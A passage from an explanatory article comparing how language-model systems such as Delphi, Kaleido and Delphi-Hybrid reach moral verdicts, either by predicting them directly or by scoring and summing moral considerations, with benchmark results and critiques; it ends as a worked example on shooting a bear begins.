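# Scoring moral considerations versus predicting moral verdicts directly in language models

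## Two ways to get a moral verdict from a language model

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue or answer the text it receives. People ask these programs moral questions, and researchers have built systems to answer them. A user describes a case, such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, and the system returns a verdict of "it's fine", "it's wrong" or "it depends".

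Some systems predict a moral verdict directly from a description of an action. Others list the considerations for and against the action, score each one and combine the scores into a verdict. Because both produce the same kind of answer, researchers can run them on the same cases and compare how often they agree with people. A difference in the results may come from scoring the considerations, or from other differences between the systems, such as a larger model or more training examples.

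### Direct prediction

In direct prediction, also called end-to-end prediction, the model maps the description of a case to a verdict with no scored steps in between. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang et al., 2021) introduced the best-known example, Delphi, which was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations. Delphi labels "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad.

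The training goal is easy to write down. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, give its likely form as minimising

−Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

where sₙ is the text of a situation and jₙ is the judgment a person gave of it. The sum is small when the model assigns a high probability to the answer that the person actually gave. Reasons appear nowhere in it. If the trained network does weigh honesty against kindness, it does so inside billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can read the weights off.

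Delphi is a supervised system, meaning that its makers trained it on labelled examples of the same task they tested it on. A general-purpose model that answers "is this wrong?" without such examples also predicts the verdict directly, but it does so zero-shot. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers (chain of thought) falls between direct prediction and scoring considerations, because it produces intermediate text but no scores.

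### The decomposed pipeline

A decomposed pipeline lists considerations, scores them, and combines the scores into a verdict. A consideration is anything that counts for or against the action, such as a value, right, duty, harm, or benefit. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes Kaleido, a system with a simple version of each step.

The pipeline begins by listing considerations. For the lie to a friend, the Kaleido paper gives honesty and the friend's well-being as examples. The system generates 100 candidates for each case, far more than it needs, then prunes them.

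The next step is to score relevance, which is how much a consideration bears on the case. Honesty is relevant to the lie, for example, but economic well-being is not. Kaleido's relevance score is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model answers "relevant" rather than "irrelevant". The system drops low-scoring candidates and near-duplicates. For training, Sorensen and colleagues labeled considerations as relevant if GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had generated them for the situation, and as irrelevant if it had generated them for other situations. They acknowledge that the model therefore learns something closer to whether GPT-4 would have listed the item. This differs from how heavily the item should weigh, but the aggregation formula uses the score as a weight.

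Valence is whether the consideration supports the action, opposes it, or could do either. Designers differ on how much of the case the scorer should see. Kaleido scores each consideration against the whole description, so its answer can change with the description. Consent could support or oppose "Leticia kisses Marco", but it opposes the act once the text adds that he doesn't agree. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models revise their beliefs as evidence comes in, instead tells the scorer to decide which way a judge would lean if they "heard ONLY this one piece of information". A background fact can therefore count as neutral even in a story where the narrator is clearly at fault.

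Last, an aggregation rule turns the scored considerations into one verdict. Kaleido's rule is a weighted sum:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

Here a is the action, v ranges over the considerations left after pruning, R(v|a) is the relevance of v to a, and V(v|a) is the valence of v. Other systems fit the weights to human judgments or replace the sum with logical constraints.

Sorensen and colleagues describe the valence scores as probabilities of the corresponding output words. V(v|a) can then be read as three numbers that add up to 1, one each for supports, opposes and either, and V(a) also has three numbers. Two details of their tests fit this reading. They set the "either" part to zero on datasets with no neutral answer, and in their templates for ETHICS, a separate benchmark of moral judgments, they use the probability of "good" as the probability of "support". The published formula does not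 divide the sums by their total. Dividing would not change the order of the three results, but Sorensen and colleagues later measure the verdict's entropy, or how evenly its probability is spread, which requires a step like this.

### A worked example

Take the lie again, with three considerations and invented scores. The last three columns multiply each valence by the relevance in the same row.

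| Consideration | Relevance | Valence (supports, opposes, either) | Supports | Opposes | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.9 | 0.05, 0.85, 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.765 | 0.090 |
| Friend's well-being | 0.9 | 0.80, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.720 | 0.045 | 0.135 |
| Duty to tell the truth | 0.7 | 0.05, 0.80, 0.15 | 0.035 | 0.560 | 0.105 |
| Sum | | | 0.800 | 1.370 | 0.330 |

The sums add up to 2.5. Dividing each by 2.5 gives about 32% supports, 55% opposes and 13% either, so the pipeline's verdict is against the lie. If the test allows only two answers, leaving out "either" makes the split 37% supports and 63% opposes.

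The duty to tell the truth largely repeats the value of honesty, though. Without that duty, the sums are 0.765, 0.810 and 0.225, or about 43% supports to 45% opposes, so a clear verdict becomes nearly a tie even though the case hasn't changed. Kaleido's pruning would not reliably catch the repetition, because it compares each candidate only with others of the same type and so never compares a duty with a value. Whether the two items are one consideration is itself a moral question. Someone who thinks people have a duty of truthfulness in addition to the value of honesty would want both in the sum.

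### What accuracy means

Accuracy in this field nearly always means agreement with human judgments. Researchers collect people's judgments on a set of cases, usually settle disagreements by majority vote, and count how often the system gives the same answer. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues), the later journal article on Delphi, acknowledges that its labels come primarily from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. It treats accuracy as a guide to which model "best reflects average human judgement". A system can score well by that standard and still be wrong about morality if the crowd is wrong.

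Measured accuracy also depends on how the test groups the answers. With three possible labels (positive, discretionary, negative), Delphi's free-form verdicts matched the human ones 80.4% of the time. Jiang and colleagues then merged positive with discretionary because the border between them is often unclear. Eating apples, for example, is good but hardly calls for moral praise. Merging the labels raised the same model's score to 93.5%, but it also made the test easier, since a system that always picked the most common label would have gone from 40.6% to 66.1%.

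Delphi's headline figure of 92.8% uses another measure. It averages two scores, 91.2% and 94.3%, from crowdworkers who judged whether Delphi's written answers were plausible. The 60.2% reported beside it for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model tested zero-shot, averages two automatic label-match scores. Mixing the measures does not favor Delphi, which averages about 96% on the automatic one, but it shows that an accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how it was measured.

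Some of the labels are hardly moral. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi's outputs include medical advice, such as that it is bad to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, and religious rules, such as that Mormons should not drink coffee. Matching one of these labels raises the score as much as matching a label about betrayal or theft.

### Is predicting a verdict the same as giving one?

Soon after Delphi appeared, Talat, Blix and colleagues objected to the whole approach in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), and in a 2022 paper they extended the argument to all models of this type. They grant that a collection of moral judgments could help describe what a population thinks, as a survey does. But they argue that a system that judges any new situation is making prescriptions, because calling an act wrong ranks one way the world could be below another. They conclude that a model that generates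 moral judgments "cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms", whatever its makers intend.

Talat and colleagues also object to treating the average moral view as correct, because doing so builds in whatever prejudice the majority holds. They cite hostility to Roma people in parts of Europe. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average is close to the truth because the ox has a weight that someone can check, but moral questions have no such measurement. Greater precision would not remove the prejudice, which is why they call models that rely on the average view "unsafe at any accuracy".

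Jiang and colleagues answered in a revised version of the Delphi paper. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has collected moral opinions from thousands of people since 1981 and published the dominant ones by country. The social scientists who run the survey don't endorse those opinions by publishing them. Moving from "most people think this" to "everyone should abide by this" takes a further argument, which Jiang and colleagues say they do not make. They also say they do not support using Delphi for real decisions, and they released the Norm Bank without endorsing its judgments. Talat and colleagues had also argued that a dataset of conflicting judgments can only yield a self-contradictory ethics. Jiang and colleagues reply that the raw material of a moral theory can be inconsistent as long as the finished theory is not, and that much of moral philosophy starts from intuitions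 that clash.

The survey comparison is only partly convincing. A survey reports percentages for a named population, whereas Delphi returns only "it's wrong", which a reader will naturally take as a judgment on the act. An answer such as "most of our American annotators would call this wrong" would come much closer to describing people's views. Delphi's developers concede that people tend to read intentions into generated text and that some may treat the system as a moral authority.

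The objection also applies to a decomposed pipeline once it outputs a verdict. Sorensen and colleagues say their system focuses on modelling diverse values rather than making judgments, but they extend it to make judgments too. A pipeline partly meets one of the critics' demands. Talat and colleagues hold that moral debate requires transparency about the norms involved, and a list of scored considerations gives people something specific to dispute.

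### Why decomposition might help

Scoring considerations separately may improve verdicts, partly because unusual cases often combine familiar parts. Delphi classified "performing genocide" as wrong but "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as okay. Jiang and colleagues noticed that harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions could flip a verdict in this way. Few people have ever labelled that combination, so a model that predicts verdicts directly has few relevant examples to learn from. Genocide and job creation are easy to judge separately, and a person weighs the enormous harm of genocide against the modest benefit of new jobs. That reasoning led Jiang and colleagues to build a hybrid version of Delphi with explicit steps.

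Scoring considerations separately also makes errors visible. When Delphi labels practising the drums okay at 12:15 and rude at 12:30, users cannot inspect any steps between the question and the answer. In the worked example above, anyone can see that truthfulness was counted twice and set one of the weights to zero. "Value Kaleidoscope", the paper that introduced Kaleido, lists among the system's advantages that users can see how each consideration contributes to the total and switch off any they do not want to count. This visibility does not raise accuracy by itself, but it makes faults easier to find and repair, which may matter more to some users than a few points on a benchmark.

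### Why it might hurt

Errors in one step carry over to the next. If the list leaves out the consideration that decides the case, no later score can make up for it. Small errors can also change the verdict when a case is close. If the example included only honesty and the friend's well-being, lowering honesty's relevance from 0.90 to 0.84 would flip the verdict, with sums of 0.762 for supports and 0.759 for opposes. Real relevance scores are much less precise than that. When Sorensen and colleagues asked 18 people about each of 700 considerations, Kaleido's scores correlated with the share who found an item relevant at only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on model size. Errors can cancel out when a sum has many terms, but not if they all favor the same side, as they do when one consideration appears under several names.

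A sum also leaves out interactions between considerations. Each one adds its amount regardless of what else is on the list, so none can override, cancel or amplify another. This fits poorly with Kaleido's own framework, which describes duties as weighty reasons "not easily overridden by competing concerns", because in a sum enough minor conveniences will outweigh a duty.

Experiments can partly measure how much is lost by adding up scores for separate acts. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten frontier models which of two people was morally better, first with one act per person and then with two. They used the choices to compute Elo ratings, which rank chess players by wins and losses, for 229 single acts and 160 people with two acts each. The summed ratings of the single acts explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of the people.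 They caution that any rule in which every act counts would predict well, so this result is not strong evidence for addition. They therefore compared people whose acts had nearly equal sums, whom an additive rule would rate about the same. In all ten models, someone with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong rated higher than someone with two minor virtues, by an average of 35 Elo points.

In the experiment, models judge people by their acts, which is a different task from judging one act by its considerations. The experiment also measures how models combine things, and people may combine them differently. On five comparisons of this type, the 25 human participants were divided, while all ten models favoured the same person. So a plain sum could differ from a model's overall judgment and still be at least as close to what people think.

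### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A difference in accuracy shows the effect of decomposition only if the two methods use the same base model, labelled data, amount of computation and test questions.

The base model is the language model before anyone adapts it to moral questions. Larger base models tend to do better whatever the method. In the Delphi experiments, replacing a smaller version of T5 with the 11-billion-parameter version raised two-way accuracy on free-form verdicts from 91.5% to 93.3%, with the same method and training data.

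Labelled data can matter more than a system's structure. Jiang and colleagues got 86.9% accuracy when they trained on a thousandth of their examples and 93.2% when they trained on all of them. A system trained on a crowd's verdicts learns how that crowd judges, including where it draws the line between acceptable and merely tolerable. A pipeline given no verdicts from the test's source is at a disadvantage unrelated to its structure.

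The pipeline usually uses more computation than direct prediction. A direct predictor may call the model only once, whereas Kaleido generates 100 candidates and then scores them. Extra calls can improve answers even when they add no moral content, for example when a researcher samples several direct verdicts and takes the most common. A compute-matched comparison therefore gives both methods the same number of model calls or generated tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

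Comparing the two systems requires testing them on the same cases with the same human labels, and scoring them with the same permitted answers and the same treatment of neutral ones. Merging two labels changed Delphi's score by 13 points, more than using either the larger base model or the full training set did.

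## Kaleido and Delphi on the same test questions

Sorensen and colleagues tested Kaleido on four datasets from the Norm Bank and reported its accuracy alongside Delphi's. Delphi scored higher on all four, by 8 to 30 percentage points. But the systems differ in training data and size as well as in whether they score considerations. Delphi had trained on almost a million labeled examples from those datasets, while Kaleido had trained on none, and Delphi's base model is nearly four times as large.

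### Building Delphi

Delphi went through three rounds of training. Google first trained T5-11B, a general language model with 11 billion parameters. Researchers then trained it on six datasets of commonsense questions, which produced a model called Unicorn. Finally, Jiang and colleagues trained Unicorn on the Norm Bank, which took about three days. They started from Unicorn because moral judgments often depend on knowing how the world works. For example, judging whether it is all right to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing that live wires are dangerous.

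The commonsense round of training added little to Delphi's accuracy, so the model's agreement with the crowd comes mainly from the Norm Bank. When Jiang and colleagues skipped that round and trained T5-11B directly on the Norm Bank, accuracy stayed at 80.4% with three possible labels and fell from 93.5% to 93.3% with two.

Four existing datasets supply the Norm Bank's free-form questions, in which Delphi reads a situation and returns a judgment.

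| Dataset | What annotators judged | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Everyday actions, taken from Reddit posts, an advice column and short stories | 810,448 | 80,372 |
| Moral Stories | A moral and an immoral way to reach the same goal in a short story | 120,000 | 12,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Whether an online post is offensive or lewd | 22,426 | 2,960 |
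| ETHICS | One- or two-sentence scenarios, chosen to be uncontroversial | 13,322 | 3,408 |

The number of distinct cases is much smaller than these counts, because Jiang and colleagues used templates to turn each action into several examples. "Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags" appears by itself, with the added fact that he failed a big test, and with his aim of releasing his frustration. Each version also appears as a question. If every action in Moral Stories has all six forms, its 12,000 test questions come from about 1,000 stories.

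The Norm Bank also contains 478,000 yes/no questions about whether a general statement is right. Jiang and colleagues made many of them by reversing judgments from Social Chemistry. For example, they changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and trained Delphi to disagree with the reversed version.

One Delphi experiment suggests a reason to score considerations separately. A smaller model trained only on simple actions, such as "ignoring", reached 87.1% accuracy. Another copy, trained on a random sample that included combined cases such as "ignoring a phone call from my friend during the working hours", reached 89.7% with only a seventh as many examples. A direct predictor apparently learns to judge combinations much better when its training data includes them, but there are far too many combinations for anyone to label.

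### Building Kaleido

Kaleido learned from GPT-4 rather than from a crowd. Sorensen and colleagues began with 1.3 million situations that the public had typed into Delphi's online demo. They used another language model to filter out entries that were not actions or had no moral content, and they cut toxic and sexual material to about 5% of the total, leaving about 31,000 situations. The set still reflects what people like to ask Delphi. Its largest cluster, with 732 situations, is about stealing bread to feed the hungry.

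GPT-4 then listed the values, rights and duties that could be relevant to each situation. For each one, it wrote a short explanation and assigned a valence. The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 considerations, about seven per situation, and cost $1,043.80 to generate.

Three crowdworkers checked each item in a tenth of the dataset. All three approved 91% of the considerations and 87% of the valences, and they suggested a missing consideration only 0.35% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues also ran a larger survey of about 600 people in the United States, recruited to include marginalized groups. These respondents personally agreed with 81% of the items, but said a perspective was missing 30% of the time. Many did not say what was missing, so the true rate of omissions is hard to judge.

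Sorensen and colleagues made Kaleido by training the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, a version of T5 that can follow instructions, on ValuePrism. It learned four tasks: generating a consideration, judging its relevance, judging its valence, and explaining how it relates to the action.

For a new situation, the system goes through its 100 candidate considerations in order of relevance. It drops any that fall below a cutoff, or whose wording or meaning is too close to one it has already kept. About eight remain and enter the weighted sum. Sorensen and colleagues chose the cutoffs that made the lists most similar to GPT-4's, not the ones that made the verdicts most accurate.

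People preferred Kaleido's lists of moral considerations to GPT-4's 55.5% of the time across 200 situations. Sorensen and colleagues also trained the same base model on the same data to write the whole list in one pass, and people preferred that model's lists to GPT-4's only 42.5% of the time. This suggests that generating many candidates and filtering them helped. Part of the benefit may come from length, since the one-pass lists were shorter and a Kaleido setting that kept about 11 items reached 58.0%. These comparisons cover only the lists, and a better list does not guarantee a better verdict.

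### The scores

The table gives the percentage of test questions on which each system matched the human label. The majority-class row shows the score for always giving the most common label.

| System | Social Bias Frames | ETHICS | Moral Stories | Social Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 82.9 | 86.2 | 86.5 | 78.0 |
| Kaleido | 64.4 | 77.9 | 75.4 | 48.2 |
| Kaleido after calibration | 69.3 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 63.0 |
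| Majority class | 63.1 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| Random guess | 33.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |

Kaleido without calibration beats always predicting the majority class by about 26 points on ETHICS and 25 on Moral Stories, but by less than 2 on Social Bias Frames and Social Chemistry. An obvious difference between these pairs is the number of permitted answers. ETHICS and Moral Stories have no neutral label, so Sorensen and colleagues made Kaleido choose between support and oppose. On the other two datasets, it could also give a neutral verdict.

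One likely reason is that "neutral" means different things in Kaleido and Social Chemistry. Social Chemistry annotators labeled an action "discretionary" when they considered the choice to be up to the individual. Kaleido's "either" means that a consideration might support or oppose the action depending on the details. Eating an apple is discretionary, but nutrition clearly supports it and hardly anything opposes it, so a sum of considerations would favor it.

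Social Bias Frames has a similar mismatch. Its annotators judged whether a post was offensive or lewd, a narrower question than whether posting it was acceptable overall. When Sorensen and colleagues ran Kaleido on these posts, the most common opposing considerations included respect, equality and tolerance, and the most common supporting ones included freedom of speech, humor and honesty. Free speech is a reason to let someone post a cruel joke, but it has no bearing on whether the joke is offensive, so including it in the sum counts against the correct label.

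### Why Delphi's scores are below 92.8%

Delphi's four scores are all well below its headline figure of 92.8%, because that figure averages plausibility ratings. Jiang and colleagues showed crowdworkers 1,000 of Delphi's written answers to free-form questions and 1,000 to yes/no questions. For each answer, the majority of three raters decided whether it was plausible.

A plausibility rating is more lenient than a label match. If Delphi answers "it's okay" to a question about eating apples and the stored label is "good", a rater will probably accept the answer, but an automatic comparison with three labels counts it as an error. On the free-form questions, the ratings are about 11 points higher than the label-match scores.

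The yes/no questions raise the average further because Delphi scores 98.0% on them by the automatic measure. Sorensen and colleagues left these questions out of their comparison.

The lower scores fit the 79.6% three-label accuracy that Jiang and colleagues reported for Delphi on the free-form test questions. Weighting the four scores in the table by dataset size gives 79.5%. Social Chemistry has the most influence on that average because it contributes 81% of the questions.

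### What calibration recovers

Sorensen and colleagues noticed that Kaleido's verdicts did not match the datasets' label frequencies, so they added a logistic regression as a calibration step. This small statistical model predicts the dataset's label from Kaleido's output scores. For each label, it multiplies the scores by fitted coefficients and adds a constant. It then picks the label with the highest total.

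Suppose, using invented numbers, that Kaleido scores eating an apple as 50% supports, 10% opposes and 40% either. Without calibration the verdict is "supports", which doesn't match the crowd's label of "discretionary". If most actions that score above 30% on "either" have that label, the regression will learn to predict it for them. That would correct many verdicts at once, even though the regression doesn't use the text of the actions.

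Calibration raised accuracy on Social Chemistry by 14.8 points, closing half of the gap to Delphi. The regression uses only Kaleido's scores, so the information behind that gain was already in them. The scores separated the cases better than Kaleido's verdicts suggested, but the boundaries between its three answers did not match the annotators'. Always giving the most common label scores only 46.7%, so the regression did more than learn which label that was. On Social Bias Frames, the gain was 4.9 points.

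Calibration added only 0.1 points on ETHICS and 0.8 on Moral Stories. With two permitted answers, calibration can adjust only one boundary, which was already close to its best position. Mismatched labels of this kind therefore cannot explain Delphi's remaining leads of 8 points on ETHICS and 10 on Moral Stories. Either Kaleido's final scores lack information needed to separate the remaining cases, or Delphi learned habits of these particular annotators that a system could not learn without their labels.

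Summing may have discarded some of the missing information, because it reduces the scores of about eight considerations to three numbers. A conflict between two lives and a conflict between two minor conveniences can then produce the same totals. A regression on the individual considerations, rather than on the totals, could treat these cases differently, so the calibrated figures are a minimum for what someone could extract from Kaleido's scores.

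The calibrated system is no longer strictly zero-shot, because the regression learns from the labels of the dataset it is tested on. It still learns far less from those labels than Delphi did.

### Which step causes the errors

Valence looks like the more reliable of the two scores. Sorensen and colleagues had crowdworkers check the labels on about 700 considerations. The workers accepted 92.0% of Kaleido's labels and 93.1% of those from GPT-4, the larger model whose output Kaleido was trained on. As with Delphi's headline figure, the acceptance rate is higher than the rate of exact agreement. Kaleido's valences matched the ones GPT-4 had written for the same considerations only 80.8% of the time.

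Isolated valence errors would rarely change a clear verdict. If eight equally weighted considerations all oppose an action, and the system gets each valence wrong 8% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least four are wrong is about 0.2%. But Kaleido gets 22% of the ETHICS questions wrong, even though they were deliberately chosen to be clear cases. These scenarios differ from the ones on which people rated the valences, so Kaleido may make more valence errors here. Even so, most of the failures probably have another cause, such as missing considerations, poor weights, or valence errors that occur together.

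Kaleido's published outputs include an example of errors that occur together. For "driving at the maximum speed of the road", Kaleido listed rule-following, law-abiding behavior, and a duty to follow traffic laws, and scored all three as opposing the action. Driving at the speed limit is legal, so on the most natural reading all three valences are wrong, and the sum counts one misunderstanding three times. Kaleido also listed safety, a right to safety, and a right to life and physical integrity, which overlap heavily, and scored them as opposing the action too. Only efficiency was scored as supporting it.

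Another output shows that Kaleido's explanations are not a reliable guide to its scores. For gambling with one's boss, Kaleido explains how gambling may show loyalty, but wrongly gives loyalty the valence "opposes". The model produces the explanation and the valence as separate tasks, so they can disagree.

Relevance appears to be the weaker score. Its correlation with people's ratings is 0.25 to 0.31, so it accounts for only 6% to 10% of the variation in their answers. However, those answers varied little, since people's rate of agreement with each other implies that they called about 94% of the items relevant. Even a good score will correlate weakly when nearly every item gets the same answer. The low correlation therefore leaves the weights unproven, but it is only weak evidence that they are bad.

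Kaleido recognizes which considerations GPT-4 had listed for a situation, the relevance task it trained on, with 88.4% accuracy. That makes the relevance score useful for filtering out irrelevant considerations, but it is harder to justify as a weight. In "performing genocide if it creates jobs", employment and the right to life are both plainly relevant, and both could score close to 1. The verdict would then depend largely on how many considerations the system happened to list on each side. Rerunning the four datasets with equal weights for all remaining considerations would show how much the relevance scores contribute to accuracy.

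### Adjustable weights and disagreement

Kaleido's scores can do more than produce a verdict. Someone who wanted to know only whether a post is offensive could set the weights of freedom of speech and humor to zero, which would bring the sum closer to the Social Bias Frames annotators' judgments. Delphi has no equivalent control, and changing its answers consistently requires new training data. Kaleido's users can also change the cutoffs to get longer or shorter lists.

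A system that looks for considerations on both sides might invent a case for something indefensible. Sorensen and colleagues wrote a test set of ten plainly bad actions, including genocide and neglecting one's child, and ten plainly good ones. Kaleido produced no supporting considerations for the bad actions and no opposing ones for the good. They call this limited evidence. The test did not include bad actions said to serve an attractive purpose, the type that misled Delphi.

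The verdict also carries information about how much people are likely to disagree. Sorensen and colleagues measured this with the verdict's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the verdict on each of the three answers. A split of 3% "supports", 95% "opposes" and 2% "either" has an entropy of about 0.3 bits. The lie to a friend splits 32%, 55% and 13%, which gives about 1.4 bits, close to the maximum of 1.6.

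Sorensen and colleagues tested entropy on two datasets. MoralChoice contains 687 scenarios designed to be clear and 680 designed to be ambiguous. In Social Chemistry, annotators had estimated what share of people would agree with a judgment, and the researchers compared judgments with at least 99% expected agreement to those with less than 50%. Higher entropy predicted ambiguity in MoralChoice and controversy in Social Chemistry, although Kaleido had not been trained to predict either.

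This makes a near-tie more useful, because it can indicate that people would disagree. But entropy is equally high whether strong considerations conflict or the model is unsure about each one, so a user has to look at the individual scores to see why the verdict is divided.

Direct predictors can produce an entropy score too. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi's positive, neutral and negative scores to choose between continuations of a story, and those scores would also give an entropy for any moral question. Only a comparison on the same scenarios could show whether the considerations make Kaleido's entropy a better indicator of disagreement than Delphi's.

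### Does direct prediction win?

The table shows that Delphi predicts these labels better than Kaleido does. The systems differ in size, training data and training task, so the comparison can't establish that direct prediction is the better method.

Size probably explains little of the gap. Jiang and colleagues also trained a version of Delphi from T5-large, which has about 770 million parameters, a quarter as many as Kaleido. This version scored 80.0% with three labels, almost the same as the full model's 80.4%. So a direct predictor smaller than Kaleido can do well on these questions if it has trained on their labels.

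The labels matter much more. Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-3 on free-form questions from the Norm Bank, with no examples and with 30 labeled examples in the prompt. The examples raised accuracy from 41.7% to 49.9% with three possible labels, and from 52.3% to 68.9% with two. The model and method stayed the same, so the improvement came from showing the model how the annotators label cases. Delphi was trained on more than 30,000 times as many examples.

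A stronger model does not remove the disadvantage. In their journal article, Jiang and colleagues report 79.5% for GPT-4 with no examples, against 92.8% for Delphi. GPT-4 wrote Kaleido's training data, but here it predicted verdicts directly, so a system can evidently trail Delphi by a wide margin on these datasets without scoring separate considerations. If GPT-4's figure comes from automatic label matching, as GPT-3's zero-shot figure did, the gap would be slightly larger on a common measure. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence of how the best models of 2026 would do.

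Kaleido's zero-shot status also needs qualifying, because its training situations came from the Delphi demo and the Norm Bank contains many similar short descriptions. This may have given Kaleido some advantage over a system trained on unrelated text. Kaleido did not get the answers this way, because GPT-4 wrote the considerations, and Sorensen and colleagues used Delphi's verdicts on those situations only to analyze the finished dataset. However, GPT-4 may have seen the public source datasets during its own training, so their labels could have influenced Kaleido indirectly.

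A second set of results compares the systems more fairly. The full ETHICS benchmark has five tasks, and only short scenarios from the commonsense task are in the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 labeled examples of each task to Delphi and to a T5-11B model with no earlier moral training. Sorensen and colleagues tested Kaleido with no training on the tasks, and ChatGPT with a few examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy on the standard test sets.

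| Task | Kaleido | Delphi | T5-11B | ChatGPT | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 17.5 | 55.6 | 33.9 | 17.6 | 6.3 |
| Deontology (duties) | 19.8 | 49.6 | 16.9 | 20.6 | 6.3 |
| Virtue | 33.1 | 29.5 | 1.6 | 24.9 | 8.2 |
| Utilitarianism | 76.5 | 84.9 | 82.8 | 59.4 | 50.0 |
| Commonsense | 71.5 | 81.0 | 69.9 | 80.3 | 50.0 |

Scores on the first three tasks are low because a system gets credit only if it answers every question in a group of four or five correctly.

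Delphi leads on four tasks and Kaleido on one, virtue, in which the system decides whether a character trait fits a scenario. T5-11B beat Kaleido on justice by 16 points although it was trained on only 100 moral examples. That suggests that even a little training on a test's format and labels can raise scores a lot. Kaleido also had some help of this kind, because Sorensen and colleagues tried up to ten question templates per task and kept the one that scored best on 1,000 labeled training examples.

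These results don't show whether adding up considerations helps, because Kaleido did not list or sum any. For justice, Sorensen and colleagues asked only whether fairness supports the scenario, and for virtue they asked only whether the trait is relevant. In effect, they used Kaleido as a direct predictor that had been trained on considerations instead of verdicts. Its better result on virtue suggests that this training can be useful even without a rule for combining considerations.

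A fair test of decomposition would use two copies of the same 3-billion-parameter model and one set of Norm Bank labels. One copy would learn to predict the labels directly. The other would score considerations as Kaleido does, and a small model would learn from the labels how to combine the scores. Most of the materials are available. In Delphi's public code release, *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues offer the Norm Bank to researchers who fill in a form and Delphi's trained models to those who contact the lead author. Sorensen and colleagues trained Kaleido in five sizes, the largest of which has 11 billion parameters, the same as Delphi.

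## Delphi-Hybrid: one model with and without decomposition

Delphi-Hybrid, a later system from Jiang and colleagues, allows a closer comparison with Delphi than Kaleido does, since Kaleido differs from Delphi in too many ways to show the effect of decomposition. Delphi-Hybrid breaks a case into pieces, runs the trained Delphi model on each piece, and combines the results with hand-written moral rules. Both systems use the same trained Delphi model, so neither its size nor its training on the Norm Bank can explain a difference in accuracy. Delphi-Hybrid scored 3.7 percentage points higher than Delphi on difficult, morally charged questions and 2.0 points lower on a sample from the Norm Bank.

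Delphi-Hybrid also uses two other language models, GPT-3 and COMET, and runs Delphi several times per case instead of once. Some of the gain could therefore come from the knowledge those models supply or from the extra computation, rather than from decomposition.

### From one event to many judgments

Delphi-Hybrid first splits the event into parts. A parser tags each word's part of speech and cuts the sentence at words such as "because", "if", "when", "by" and "for". The main part contains the leading verb and describes the action to judge. "Shooting a bear to save your child" becomes "shooting a bear" and "save your child".

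GPT-3 then paraphrases the event, for example as "defending your child by shooting a bear". The system keeps a paraphrase only if it matches the original in length and in the roles of its participants, and if the two imply each other. Delphi judges the original event, the paraphrases and the parts as positive, neutral or negative.

The rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the morality that thoughtful people already use in everyday decisions. Five of his ten rules forbid killing, causing pain, disabling, and depriving people of freedom or pleasure. The other five forbid deceiving, cheating, breaking promises, breaking the law, and neglecting one's duty. Jiang and colleagues do not endorse Gert's theory over others, and say a different set of rules could replace his.

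To apply a rule against killing, Delphi-Hybrid has to identify events that involve killing, even when the description doesn't use the word, as in "shooting a bear". It uses COMET, a model trained on 1.33 million items of commonsense knowledge, to infer what an event involves. COMET takes an event and a type of relation, such as what the person wanted or needed beforehand, and generates five short inferences. Delphi-Hybrid uses eleven relations, which gives 55 inferences per event. For "shooting a bear", they include "kills a bear", "to have a gun" and "brave".

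The system counts the words in these inferences that signal a moral concept, and the rules compare the counts. One rule labels an event neutral if the inferences point more strongly to "protect consciousness" than to killing, since saving a life may justify taking one. The wording follows a definition of killing as causing a permanent loss of consciousness. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), which applies Gert's rules to the MoralChoice scenarios, uses the same definition.

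### Choosing which judgments to keep

The judgments often clash, so Delphi-Hybrid links each pair that violates a logical constraint. Two judgments about the same moral concept should agree, for example, and so should two judgments when one implies the other. Jiang and colleagues call the result a moral constraint graph. A solver then picks the judgments to keep by maximizing

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

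Here xᵢ is 1 if the solver keeps judgment i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is that judgment's weight. The second sum runs over the clashing pairs. The inequality forces xᵢⱼ to be 0 when the solver keeps both judgments in a pair and allows it to be 1 otherwise. This is a maximum satisfiability (MAX-SAT) problem, in which a solver tries to satisfy constraints with the greatest total weight.

Delphi's verdicts on the original event and its paraphrases each have a weight of 3. The rules and Delphi's verdicts on the parts each have a weight of 1. The system answers with the majority verdict among the judgments that remain after the solver finishes.

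The formula makes the rules weaker than the word "constraint" suggests. Keeping a clashing pair adds a penalty of one point, while dropping a judgment adds a penalty equal to its weight. Dropping Delphi's verdict on the original event therefore lowers the total penalty only if the verdict clashes with at least four judgments that stay. A single rule, such as one against killing, cannot act as a veto. The weights affect only which judgments the solver drops, because in the published description each remaining judgment counts equally in the final vote.

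### Shooting a bear to save your child

The table gives a small version of the bear case with invented verdicts and clashes. It includes two versions of the rule against killing because Jiang and colleagues implemented each principle in several ways.
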